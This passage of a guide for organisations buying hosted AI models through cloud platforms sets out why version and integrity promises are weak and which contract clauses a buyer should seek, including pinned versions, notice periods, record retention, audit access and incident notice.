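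Bedrock's wider coverage doesn't guarantee the model's integrity. An audit of AWS's security controls might not compare AWS's copy of Claude with Anthropic's files, and it wouldn't tell the hospital how Anthropic trained the model.

Promises about versions are similarly weak because they appear in product documentation. Anthropic promises there to keep the weights behind a model ID fixed, and Microsoft and Google promise two weeks' notice of certain changes. A customer should check whether its contract includes that documentation and whether the seller can change it without the customer's agreement. A Bedrock customer also needs AWS to promise fixed weights, because AWS runs the servers.

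### Clauses a buyer needs

A buyer with enough bargaining power should ask for the following five clauses. The time limits are suggestions.

A pinned-version clause requires the seller to serve the agreed version or return an error. The contract should identify that version by its manifest hash or, for a closed model, by a cryptographic commitment that an auditor can open. If the contract gives only a name, the seller could install different weights under that name and still claim to comply. The contract should also fix the numerical precision and forbid fallback to another model without the buyer's consent.

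The seller gives 30 days' notice of changes that could invalidate the buyer's tests, and keeps the old version running in the meantime. Two weeks is short for a bank that has to repeat its tests and get approval. For urgent security fixes, the seller explains the change within a day of making it.

The seller's duty to keep the version record, deployment history and serving settings has to last for as long as someone might dispute an answer, even after the contract ends. Ten years would match the EU code's retention period for developers' documentation.

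**Audit access.** An independent auditor, bound by confidentiality, can compare the platform's manifest with the developer's signed one and trace a sample of past answers to the servers that produced them. The buyer should choose the sample, so the platform can't prepare only the records it knows are good. The platform may need the developer's permission to show an auditor anything about a closed model, and it should get that permission before it signs the contract.

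An incident-notice clause would require the seller to report any confirmed use of the wrong model version or settings within, say, 72 hours, and to give the dates, symptoms and affected requests. An ordinary data-breach clause may not cover such errors. For example, Anthropic's routing error in 2025 sent requests to the wrong servers, but nobody stole any data.

A relay can promise only what its own suppliers have promised it, so a buyer should ask it for a list of every company on the route and require it to put the same clauses in its contracts with them. A small customer usually has to accept standard terms, but it can still choose a pinned model ID and keep its own log of requests, answers and dates.
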